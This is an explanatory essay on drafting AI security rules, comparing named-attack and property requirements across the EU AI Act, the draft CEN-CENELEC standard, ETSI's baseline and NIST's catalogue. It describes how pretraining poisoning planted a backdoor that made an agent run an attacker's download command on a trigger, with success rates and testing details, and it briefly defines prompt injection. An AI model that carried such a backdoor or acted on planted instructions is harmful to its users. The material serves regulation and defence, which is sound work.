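# Should AI safety rules name specific attacks or state the properties a system must keep?

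## How training pipelines are attacked and how rules reach them

Governments have begun to write rules that require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to protect those systems from tampering. Such a rule can take two forms. A *named-attack requirement* obliges developers to defend against listed attacks, or families of attack. An example is "Developers shall take measures against data poisoning", where data poisoning means changing or planting training data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. A *property requirement* states something that must stay true of the system whatever attackers try, such as "Outsiders shall not be able to alter the behaviour of the system."

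Researchers keep finding new ways to tamper with models, so it matters which form of rule keeps pace with them and which form an inspector can check. These two aims seem to conflict. If a rule lists attacks, an inspector can try a known poisoning technique on a system and count how often it works, but a developer who has dealt with every attack on the list has complied even if a newer, unlisted attack would succeed. The sentence about outsiders, which states a property, covers the newer attack too, but to verify it the inspector would have to rule out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. How serious these problems are depends on what attackers can reach while a developer builds a model, and on which level of the legal system sets the detailed requirements.

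### The training pipeline

A *training pipeline* is all the steps that produce a language model, together with the code and ready-made components those steps use. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a complete pipeline at small scale to attack it. Its steps follow the usual order.

A training pipeline begins with data collection, and developers gather text mostly from the public web. Hu and colleagues, for example, took 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Anyone who can publish a web page can interfere at this step without breaking into anything. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), a paper on defences against poisoning, cites earlier demonstrations that adversaries can easily manipulate such sources.

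In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across all the collected text. Outsiders can influence this step only through text they planted earlier. Doing more requires access to the developer's machines or training software.

Post-training turns the raw predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by typing commands into a terminal. Hu and colleagues' pipeline had three post-training stages. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example conversations to imitate. Preference training gives it pairs of answers with the better one marked. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks that a program can check. Anyone who supplies the examples or ratings could interfere, including contractors, data vendors, contributors to public datasets, and users whose feedback the developer uses for training.

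Researchers disagree about how exposed post-training is to attack. Hu and colleagues assume that developers usually curate post-training data privately and that it is safe, but the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) collects attacks on this data, including attacks on the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines poisoning of supervised fine-tuning and preference training in the same pipeline. The effects of poisoning the two stages added up, and splitting a fixed amount of poison between them worked better than putting it all in either one. The assumption of clean data is probably sound for the largest laboratories and weaker for smaller developers, who often rely on public datasets, as Hu and colleagues partly did.

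Conversion and release come last. Developers often convert a finished model into a smaller form, for instance by quantisation, which stores its numerical weights with less precision. Because the converted weights no longer exactly match the trained ones, whoever runs the conversion or maintains its software has an opportunity to tamper with the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), discusses quantised models separately among the field's challenges. The developer then either keeps the model on its own servers or publishes the weights for others to download and build on. If the weights are published, strangers can circulate altered copies. In a 2025 slide presentation, Vassilev warned that open models give attackers an opportunity for poisoning and that fine-tuning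 may give them another.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Suppose a firm is building a model that sorts job applications. An attacker publishes a few hundred web pages (career advice, forum answers, newsletters) that mention in passing that graduates of the Harlow Vale Institute make outstanding employees. The pages end up in the firm's training data. The finished model sorts other applications sensibly, but it puts any application that mentions Harlow Vale at the top.

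Planting the pages was data poisoning. The hidden behaviour is a *backdoor*, and the name "Harlow Vale Institute", the input that sets it off, is the *trigger*. The attacker could instead have tampered with a ready-made language model on a public download site and waited for the firm to build its sorter on it. That would have been *model poisoning*, and searching the firm's own data would not have revealed it. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers cybersecurity, also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. Other sources use the terms more loosely. Vassilev and colleagues list model poisoning under three headings, depending on whether the attacker wants to disable a system, corrupt its output or reach it through a supplier.

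The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. If the firm submits 100 applications that mention Harlow Vale and 80 are ranked at the top, the rate is 80%. Some of those 80 might have ranked there on merit, so the firm should also submit the same 100 applications without the name as a control.

Hu and colleagues ran controls of this sort on a more dangerous backdoor. They mixed poisoned documents into the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total, and left post-training clean. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. It was meant to make the agent issue a command that would download and run a script from the attacker's server. The largest of their three models, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger. Models trained without the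 poison never did. Ordinary quality tests did not reveal the backdoor either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

The experiment's timing and counting method both matter for anyone drafting a test. The success rate stayed low after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent works, and then reached 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning on clean data. An inspector who examined the model between those steps would have found little. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Counting this way raises the figure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at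 least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so a 5% chance per attempt becomes about 81% over 32 attempts. A rule that sets a maximum success rate therefore has to fix the number of attempts too.

Every such result also depends on a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker is assumed to know, reach and be able to change. In the invented case, the attacker can publish web pages but cannot see the firm's code. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data and does not know the model's design, the rest of the data or the software around the finished agent. Researchers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box if the attacker can only send it queries, and grey-box for anything in between (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal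 Large Language Models*). Property requirements also need a threat model. The specimen sentence gives one in the word "outsiders", which leaves out the employee who edits the training code.

### The layers of a rule

A legal duty normally reaches an engineer through several layers. The top layer is a statute, which binds everyone it covers and tends to be general. The next is a technical standard, which gives specifications that experts have agreed on, usually for voluntary use. Guidance either explains how an authority reads the statute or, like the NIST catalogue, offers advice with no legal force. The bottom layer is a test with an *acceptance criterion*, the measured result at which a system passes. For the job-application sorter, the statute might require only that the system withstand tampering. The standard might then require the firm to record the origin of every pre-trained component,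 and guidance might explain who counts as an outsider. An examiner might test the system by submitting 1,000 applications containing a suspected trigger, and pass it if fewer than ten of them rise to the top because of the trigger.

Any of these layers can list specific attacks. A statute that states only a property the system must keep may rely on a standard that names many attacks, so a reader cannot tell from the statute alone which approach a country has chosen.

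The European Union uses this layering systematically. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws since 1985 have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the AI Act follows the same method. The Act's security article applies only to high-risk systems, which, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, a phrase too vague for engineers to build to on its own.

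Standards bodies are supposed to fill the gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the procedure. The Commission first sends them a request that identifies the legal requirements to cover. The request for the AI Act covers ten areas, including cybersecurity, and went to two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards. When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission compares it with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches each legal requirement to clauses of the standard. The text then becomes a *harmonised standard* with legal effect.

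Following the harmonised standard gives a provider a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities must presume the provider complies with the law unless they can prove otherwise. Suppose the firm with the job-application sorter has fully followed a harmonised cybersecurity standard. An authority that suspects the Harlow Vale backdoor must then show that the sorter falls short of the Act. The standard is voluntary, but a firm that ignores it has to make its own case for compliance. Most firms will presumably prefer to follow the standard, so its wording may shape their behaviour more than the wording of the Act does.

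The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, an unofficial copy of the provision. On a natural reading, a standard that covered poisoned data but not conversion would give a provider no presumption about conversion. The European Commission must issue guidelines on the security article, but these interpret the duty without creating a presumption. The Act's codes of practice, such as the one for general-purpose models, don't create one either. A high-risk system can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements without following the AI standards, if it meets those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. For testing, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", a list that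 does not name cybersecurity.

The Act places the security duty on the provider of the finished system, who may have had no part in most of the pipeline. A firm that builds a CV sorter on a bought language model, for example, never sees the pretraining data. Article 25(4), as amended, therefore requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. So a provider can demand this information from the company that trained the underlying model, but not from the volunteers who maintain an open-source conversion program.

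### When the European duties apply

None of these duties on high-risk systems binds anyone yet. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, chiefly because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Official Journal, which is authoritative, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The two institutions' presidents signed the text on 8 July, and the Journal published it on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service with updates to October 2026, instead gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date.

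These are now the main dates, according to the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
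| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including cybersecurity, for the uses in Annex III (such as employment, education and credit) |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I (such as medical devices and toys) |

The delay is sixteen months for the Annex III uses and a year for the Annex I products. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the rules start to apply to its category is exempt until its design changes significantly, so the firm with the job-application sorter could launch in November 2027 and remain exempt until it made such a change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

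## Requirements that name attacks

A named-attack requirement lists attacks and, for each one, requires the developer either to have measures against it or to pass a test against it. The choice between measures and tests matters because a developer can have measures that work poorly. Suppose the firm with the job-application sorter screens its training data for suspicious pages but misses most of them. The firm complies with a rule that requires measures against data poisoning, but it may well fail a rule that allows no more than 1% of applications to rise to the top because of a planted trigger.

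How far the rule reaches then depends on whether the list is complete and on how broadly each entry describes an attack.

### Closed and open lists

A *closed list* is complete, so developers have no duty to address an attack that isn't on it. An *open list* gives examples, which drafters usually signal with "including", "such as" or "e.g.". On its own, an open list leaves developers unsure which other attacks it covers. For example, a rule requiring measures against "attacks such as data poisoning" might or might not cover tampering with the program that converts a finished model. Like poisoning, this tampering happens before release, but it doesn't change the training data.

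Drafters can reduce the guesswork by stating a general duty and then listing the attacks as examples. A developer can then check an unlisted attack against the duty instead of judging whether it resembles the examples. The EU legislature did roughly this in Article 15(5) of the AI Act.

### Levels of naming

An entry on the list can name a *family* of attacks, a single published *technique*, or one *instance*, such as a known trigger or a particular tampered file.

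| Level | Example | New attacks that the entry also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Data poisoning | Any future technique that manipulates training data |
| Technique | The method of Hu and colleagues, who planted pretraining documents that taught an agent to run an attacker's command | The same method with other triggers or commands |
| Instance | The name "Harlow Vale Institute" as a trigger | None |

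How broadly a requirement names attacks can matter more than whether its list is open. A closed list whose only entry is "data poisoning" covers poisoning techniques invented later, but a closed list of a thousand known triggers doesn't cover a new one that an attacker picks.

Broad entries are also vaguer. "Measures against data poisoning" can mean measures against at least one kind of data poisoning or against every kind. A firm that blocks one notorious website complies under the first reading. Under the second, it must also stop techniques that nobody has published, and the entry becomes a small property requirement that outsiders shall not be able to change the model's behaviour through its training data. Entries for techniques and instances largely avoid this problem, because an inspector can reproduce a published method or type in a known trigger. The European texts mostly name families,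 so their drafters have had to add wording on how much defence is enough.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The first sentence of Article 15(5) states a property and names no technique. It requires high-risk systems to withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs.

The technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues read this as an admission that complex models cannot resist every attack, partly because nobody can anticipate all types of attack and partly because attackers adapt to each defence. In their reading, appropriateness depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. A backdoor that denies other applicants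 a fair hearing plausibly poses such a risk, though one that only embarrasses the firm probably doesn't.

Only then does the paragraph name attacks. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act site, the solutions for "AI specific vulnerabilities" must include, "where appropriate", measures against:

- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)
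- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion)
- confidentiality attacks, which extract secrets such as the training data
- model flaws.

The measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. The word "shall" makes them compulsory, but "where appropriate" allows a provider to leave some out if it can defend the omission. For example, a provider whose system contains no pre-trained component does not need measures against model poisoning. A provider that ignored data poisoning because screening is expensive would find that much harder to defend.

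The Commission's site also carries a plain-language summary of the article, but the summary has no legal force. It leaves out model flaws and keeps only "prevent" from the article's five verbs. A small firm that relied on the summary would therefore work from a shorter list than the one it must legally follow.

#### Is the list open?

Nolte and colleagues treat the list as non-exhaustive, which fits the word "include". Recital 76 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading. It introduces data poisoning with "e.g." and adds membership inference, which Article 15(5) does not name separately. In this attack, someone works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Recitals explain a law's reasoning and are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight. A provider would therefore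 be unwise to ignore an attack just because the list omits it.

The entries on the list correspond to parts of a system: the training data, the pre-trained components, the inputs and the model. Nolte and colleagues also conclude that a provider must assess each part separately and then combine the results, because one overall assessment of the system would not be enough. The firm with the sorter would still have to examine the language model it bought, even if the sorter handled misleading applications well.

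#### What makes a vulnerability AI-specific?

The named attacks matter legally only as examples of attacks on AI-specific vulnerabilities, a term the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment that replaces the AI model with a non-AI model, one that follows rules written by human experts. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. A system that infers its own rules from data still counts as AI for this purpose.

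The Harlow Vale backdoor passes the test easily, because the planted web pages would have no effect if the firm replaced its sorter with a handwritten points system. A stolen administrator password fails, because a thief could use it to reorder the applications in either system. The test gives a less certain answer for software that handles the model, such as a conversion program. A handwritten points system has no weights to convert, so the replacement would remove that weakness. But attackers can also tamper with the tools that build ordinary software, so a lawyer could get the opposite answer by describing the weakness as "untrusted build tools".

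#### "Model flaws" and other gaps

Unlike the other entries on the list, "model flaws" names no attack. Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart for the term in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a mistake in the code, but the other entries describe attacks that work even on a model with no bugs. A model that learns from poisoned data, for example, is doing what its designers built it to do. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading "model flaws" as flaws that enable someone to exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities, and they ask the standards bodies and the Commission for a proper definition.

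Their reading keeps the term within cybersecurity, but it is close to circular because their working definition of a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit. Describing it as a flaw that enables exploitation adds little. Depending on how broadly the entry is read, it could cover almost any unlisted attack, without warning developers which ones, or little more than coding errors. Until somebody settles the meaning, it is hard to say how much the list covers.

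The list also covers only technical solutions. Other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, expressly require organisational measures for security too, and the AI Act's own paragraph on robustness expressly requires them for accidental faults. Nolte and colleagues consider it unclear whether Article 15(5) implicitly requires such measures. This matters for poisoning because some of the obvious defences are organisational, such as vetting data suppliers or limiting who may approve a dataset. Deployers of high-risk systems must take organisational measures, but only after the system has been trained.

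The 2026 amendment postponed Article 15(5) without changing its wording, as the updated copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows, so any clarification will have to come from the lower layers.

### The draft European standard

The most important of those layers is the draft standard prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CEN and CENELEC's joint committee sent it out for comment in May 2026. Its stated purpose is to support compliance with Article 15(5), and it could eventually become a harmonised standard.

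The draft has no such status yet. According to the warning on its cover, it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service reported that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. The German standards body, DIN, sells the full draft from €149.80, according to its catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the public sample stops partway through the definitions. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission on the openness of the standard-setting process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

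#### From a list to a grid

The contents list shows how the committee turned the Act's sentence into a working document. Clause 10, "Select and implement measures", has five headings that match the Act's five entries: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and model flaws. The Act's five verbs, "prevent", "detect", "respond", "resolve" and "control", appear under each heading, which makes 25 pairings of heading and verb.

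The measures are in the part of the draft that CEN and CENELEC's members sell, but an invented row for the Harlow Vale attack shows what such a grid requires. To prevent the attack, the firm might take career advice only from sites it has vetted. To detect it, staff might search the data for groups of new pages praising the same institution. To respond, the firm might take the sorter out of service, and to resolve the attack, it might delete the pages and retrain the sorter. For control, which the draft defines as limiting, containing or managing an attack's consequences over time, the firm might have a person check any application that a single phrase moves to the top.

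The grid improves on the bare list by requiring a firm to plan for its defences failing. If the rule asked only for "measures against data poisoning", a firm could do some screening and stop. The grid still covers attacks by family, though, and its headings set no standard for the screening. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, and a separate clause covers testing.

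Clause 10.6, which follows the grid, covers threats related to generative AI, including large language models. It is not subdivided by verb and takes up less than two pages (35–36), compared with about eleven for the five headings. The draft also defines prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a system instructions that make it act against its intended use. The attacker either types the instructions in (direct injection) or hides them in a document or web page that the system will process (indirect injection). Article 15(5) does not name prompt injection, so the committee has already gone beyond the Act's vocabulary.

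#### How the draft defines its terms

The draft defines data poisoning as an attack in which "the attacker manipulates data used to train the model", and so affects the system's behaviour. The definition also covers "poisoning of data used during inference or retrieval processes". Inference is the use of the finished model, and retrieval is looking up documents to answer a question. The Act's wording covers only manipulation of the training data set. If an attacker slipped a false reference into a database that the sorter consults for each application, this would be data poisoning under the draft, even though no training data had changed.

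Model evasion is also defined broadly, as an attack in which the attacker can alter a system's correct behaviour "on specific input or classes of inputs". Security researchers normally use the term for attacks on a finished model, but this definition also covers the Harlow Vale backdoor, which alters the sorter's behaviour on one class of inputs. The backdoor could then fall under two headings of the grid. That is better than none, though a provider might reasonably be unsure which set of measures to apply.

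#### Exceptions and disclaimers

The introduction gives four principles for applying the draft, and two of them make the list less strict. Principle 3 states that security techniques are not equally mature or available for every kind of system. Where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use alternative measures and justify them in its technical documentation. Principle 4 states that eliminating all cybersecurity risks is impossible and that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

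Principle 3 seems sensible. A firm that builds on a bought language model cannot screen pretraining data it has never seen, but it can test the finished model for suspicious behaviour and explain why it did so. However, two firms can then follow the same standard with quite different defences, and someone has to judge whether each justification is good enough. The list determines less in advance as more providers rely on alternatives.

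The draft lists attacks, but it also contains process requirements, which are rules about what the developer must do. Before selecting measures, a provider works through clauses on the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks. These clauses could bring in attacks that appear under none of the headings. The most important question that the contents list leaves open is whether a provider that identifies such an attack must act on it. An annex has a section on the "evolution of threats", but the annex is informative, meaning that it explains the standard without adding requirements.

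### ETSI's baseline requirements

Europe already has one finished standard on AI security, EN 304 223, which the European standards body ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out thirteen principles that cover a system from design to disposal. The Commission asked two other bodies for AI Act standards, and following ETSI's standard creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

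In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Developers *shall* analyse threats and manage risks, and their threat modelling *should* address AI-specific attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Model inversion means inferring sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. The list is open, and covering even the attacks on it is only recommended. A developer that never considered model inversion would therefore not breach the standard, as long as it had analysed its threats adequately.

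The binding provision on resisting attacks names no techniques. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are designed "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Read literally, this is a strong property requirement, without a qualifier such as "appropriate". But elsewhere the standard states that AI systems will carry higher risk even after controls are in place, and it lets operators consider cost when choosing controls.

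According to the ETSI standard, a developer will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". The standard therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it, but does not require them to detect the poison. The record should include at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. If a researcher later exposed the Harlow Vale pages, the firm could search its records to find out whether it had trained on them.

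Under this named-attack requirement, the developer must keep a record but need not block the attack. An inspector can easily verify compliance, and a firm with no security researchers can comply. The requirement does not help a firm whose poisoned pages nobody reports.

Several other binding provisions deal with attacks that they do not name. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes of model components that they share. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so a customer can tell whether somebody altered the component in transit. Developers and operators must also rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. Both provisions help against model poisoning, a term that appears nowhere in the standard. Neither would help much if the supplier released a model that was already poisoned and the evaluations did not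 reveal its backdoor.

### NIST's catalogue of attacks

The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues names far more attacks than either European standard, but it has no legal force. It also does not recommend how much risk to tolerate, which Vassilev and colleagues consider too dependent on context. To turn the catalogue into a named-attack requirement, a legislator would have to require systems to resist the attacks it lists and specify how much resistance is enough.

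The catalogue does provide a way to tell attacks apart. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They give each class a number, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. In a clean-label backdoor attack, NISTAML.021, the attacker plants a backdoor without controlling the labels on the training examples. In the sorter's case, the attacker would be able to submit sample applications but not to decide which of them the firm marks as "good".

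These classes are narrower than a family of attacks but broader than a single technique, which could make them useful to drafters. A rule that names only "data poisoning" leaves developers to decide which kinds matter, while one that names a single paper's title would be too narrow. A regulator could instead cite a class number to identify fairly precisely which attacks it meant. The numbering is slightly untidy, however, because model poisoning has a separate number under each of its three headings. The web page for Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue also carries a June 2025 notice of an error on a page that forms part of the index. Such an error is a nuisance in a voluntary catalogue, but if a statute had copied the index, the error would remain in the law until the legislature corrected it.

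Vassilev and colleagues don't claim their catalogue is complete either. They counted more than 11,354 references on attacks against machine learning posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and they describe their definitions as a starting point. NIST plans to update the catalogue every year, but a standard that refers to it can still fall behind. ETSI's December 2025 standard lists the 2023 edition among its references, although the 2025 edition had come out that March. The reference is only informative, so developers can comply without following either edition.

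### The case for naming attacks

The main argument for naming attacks is fair notice. A firm should be able to find out what the law requires before an inspector arrives, and the phrase "an appropriate level of cybersecurity" gives it little guidance. Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 as a whole is so vague that it is difficult to tell engineers what they have to build. "Measures against data poisoning" at least identifies a subject that an engineer can look up. Vassilev and colleagues list known defences for each class of attack, along with their limits, so an engineer who knows the name of an attack can find out how to defend against it.

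How precisely firms can know what a rule requires depends on how specifically it names an attack. If the rule names a single instance, the firm knows exactly which trigger to test, but the protection is very limited because an attacker can read the rule too and will choose another trigger. Naming a family of attacks protects against more, though it leaves open how much defence is enough. The draft European standard gains some precision by dividing each family into five tasks, then loses part of it by including "where appropriate" and allowing alternatives under Principle 3. That is probably a reasonable compromise, given how much high-risk systems differ, but it weakens the claim that a list lets firms know exactly what they must do.

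Supporters of lists can also point to the value of a shared vocabulary. A provider, its data supplier and an inspector can work together more easily if "poisoning" means the same thing to all of them. NIST created its catalogue partly for this purpose, having found notable differences in terminology between communities. The European texts have not yet removed those differences. All the definitions of data poisoning cover the planted Harlow Vale pages, but they differ on which similar attacks they cover.

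| Text | An attacker changes records already in the training data | An attacker plants a document that the finished system looks up |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Covered | Not covered |
| CEN-CENELEC draft | Covered | Covered |
| ETSI | Doubtful: the definition refers to *introducing* malicious data | Not covered |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Covered | Not covered: they treat control of outside resources as a separate capability |

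The definitions of model poisoning also differ. The Act refers to pre-trained components used in training. Vassilev and colleagues include any attack in which the adversary controls the model's parameters, and one of their main examples is federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates. A participant who sends malicious updates is a model poisoner under the NIST definition. It is far from clear that the Act's wording covers this case, because an update is not obviously a pre-trained component. These differences are fixable, some of them by the Commission in its guidelines on Article 15. For now, a contract or test report that promises protection against "poisoning" needs to specify which definition it uses.

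Small firms may gain the most from a list. A firm with ten employees cannot read eleven thousand papers and decide which attacks deserve attention, but a committee can do that once for everybody. Keeping a log of web addresses and collection dates, as ETSI recommends, takes ordinary programming skill and no security research. None of these texts gives evidence that following a list makes small firms safer, so the argument rests on plausibility. It is weakest where the firm must still make the difficult judgement itself. For example, a small provider that has bought a language model must decide which cells of the grid are appropriate to a system whose training it never saw.

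A list can also cover an attack that the general wording misses. The first sentence of Article 15(5) covers attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Someone could question the job-application sorter until it reveals former applicants' personal details without altering any of these, and the sorter would go on ranking applications as before. But the list includes confidentiality attacks, so the provider must have measures against them where appropriate.

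## Requirements that state a property

The general sentence of Article 15(5) leaves out the theft of applicants' data because it protects only certain things from certain people. Every property requirement has similar limits, and a formal definition makes them explicit.

### The definition

A fully specified property requirement has this form:

> For every attacker *A* in a class *C*, the probability that *A* makes the system depart from its specified behaviour is at most ε.

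The drafter has to fill in *C*, the specified behaviour and ε. For the job-application sorter, *C* could contain everyone who can publish up to 1,000 web pages but cannot get into the firm's computers. The specified behaviour could be that an application ranks within ten places of where it would have ranked if the attacker had published nothing. The bound, ε, could be 1% of applications that mention a name the attacker chooses.

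This requirement is demanding because it must hold "for every attacker". If 99 attackers fail and the hundredth moves 40% of the applications, the sorter breaches the rule, even if the average result is good. A named-attack requirement with a pass mark has almost the same form, with "every technique on the list" in place of "every attacker in *C*".

Drafters describe *C* by what attackers can reach (public web pages, feedback forms, software that the firm downloads) and the resources they have (money, computing time, attempts), not by their methods. If *C* is "anyone who can publish 1,000 pages", the rule applies whether those pages carry fake newsletters or some trick that a researcher publishes next year. To test a draft, a drafter can ask whether an attacker could fall outside *C* by changing methods. A small variation would be enough if *C* were "anyone using the technique of Hu and colleagues".

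Hu and colleagues' threat model would work well as the class *C*. A rule could require that nobody who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can make an agent run an unrequested command on more than 1% of prompts. Their largest poisoned model would fail this requirement badly. *C* would also include the number of attempts at each prompt, as part of the attacker's budget.

Read broadly, "data poisoning" works like a small property requirement because it identifies a place that attackers can reach.

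The class *C* always needs some limit. Someone who can overwrite the finished model's weights can make it do anything, so no developer could comply with the rule if *C* included such a person.

### One duty in three forms

People often call any rule that doesn't prescribe methods "outcome-based", which blurs the difference between property and outcome requirements. A property requirement concerns a fact about the system, an *outcome requirement* concerns results in the world, and a *process requirement* concerns what the developer does. Here is the firm's duty to protect its sorter from planted pages, written in each form.

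| Form | Wording | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Nobody who can publish up to 1,000 web pages shall be able to move more than 1% of applications mentioning a chosen name by more than ten places. | Such an attack is possible, even if nobody has tried it. |
| Outcome | No applicant shall lose an interview because someone tampered with the sorter. | An applicant loses an interview this way. |
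| Process | The firm shall assess the risk of planted pages every year, record its countermeasures and report any tampering within three days. | The firm skips a step. |

A firm can comply with one version and breach another. If it trains on unscreened web text and nobody attacks, it satisfies the outcome version but probably breaches the property version. If a burglar breaks into the server room and swaps the model, harming applicants, the firm breaches the outcome version but may still satisfy the property version, because the burglar is outside *C*. If the firm carefully assesses the risk and files the paperwork but wrongly decides that planted pages are harmless, it satisfies the process version, even if Harlow Vale graduates then get interviews because of those pages.

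Outcome requirements work best when harm is easy to notice. A rejected applicant can't know that a planted newsletter put somebody else at the top, so the authority may never hear of the breach. Under a property requirement, an inspector who finds the backdoor can act before anyone loses an interview. Process requirements are the easiest to inspect because the firm produces the evidence itself, but that evidence is only indirect evidence about the sorter.

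### Chosen-ciphertext security

The most developed property requirements come from cryptography. Encryption turns a message into a scrambled text, the *ciphertext*, that only the holder of a secret key should be able to read. In 1991 Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon published a strict definition of this requirement, now known as security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack. The definition describes a game between an attacker and a referee who holds the secret key.

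1. The attacker sends the referee any ciphertexts it likes, and the referee decrypts them.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the messages and hands over the result, the challenge.
3. The attacker sends more ciphertexts for decryption. It may send anything except the challenge itself.
4. The attacker guesses which message the challenge contains.

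The encryption scheme is secure if no attacker with a feasible amount of computing power can do noticeably better than blind guessing, which succeeds half the time. In the general definition, *C* contains every program that runs within the computing limit, the specified behaviour is that a ciphertext reveals nothing about its message except its length, and ε limits the attacker's margin over guessing.

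Nobody would knowingly decrypt messages for an enemy, as the referee does, but in 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were accidentally giving attackers some of the same help. When a server received a ciphertext encrypted with RSA, it revealed whether the decrypted message was in the correct format, which was a common one. By sending roughly a million carefully chosen ciphertexts and noting the replies, an attacker could decrypt a recorded message. Rackoff and Simon's definition, then seven years old, already covered this attack, because the referee gives the attacker much more information than whether the format is correct. A scheme that met the definition would have resisted the attack even if its designers had never heard of it.

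Cryptographers can claim such broad coverage because of how they prove that a scheme meets the definition. The proof shows how to convert any successful attacker, whatever its method, into a program that solves a mathematical problem experts believe is infeasible, such as factoring an enormous number. A new attack would therefore also be a breakthrough on that problem. Someone may one day make that breakthrough, so the guarantee is conditional, but it doesn't depend on anyone having listed the attacks.

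#### Side channels

Real systems have fallen to attacks despite such proofs. After Bleichenbacher's attack, engineers recommended OAEP, a different format for RSA that cryptographers proved secure against chosen-ciphertext attack under idealised assumptions. In 2001 James Manger showed how to break some implementations of it with about a thousand ciphertexts. The proof assumed that a system rejects every invalid ciphertext in exactly the same way, but these implementations ran two checks on each decrypted message. An attacker who could tell from the error message or the response time which check had failed could gradually work out the encrypted message.

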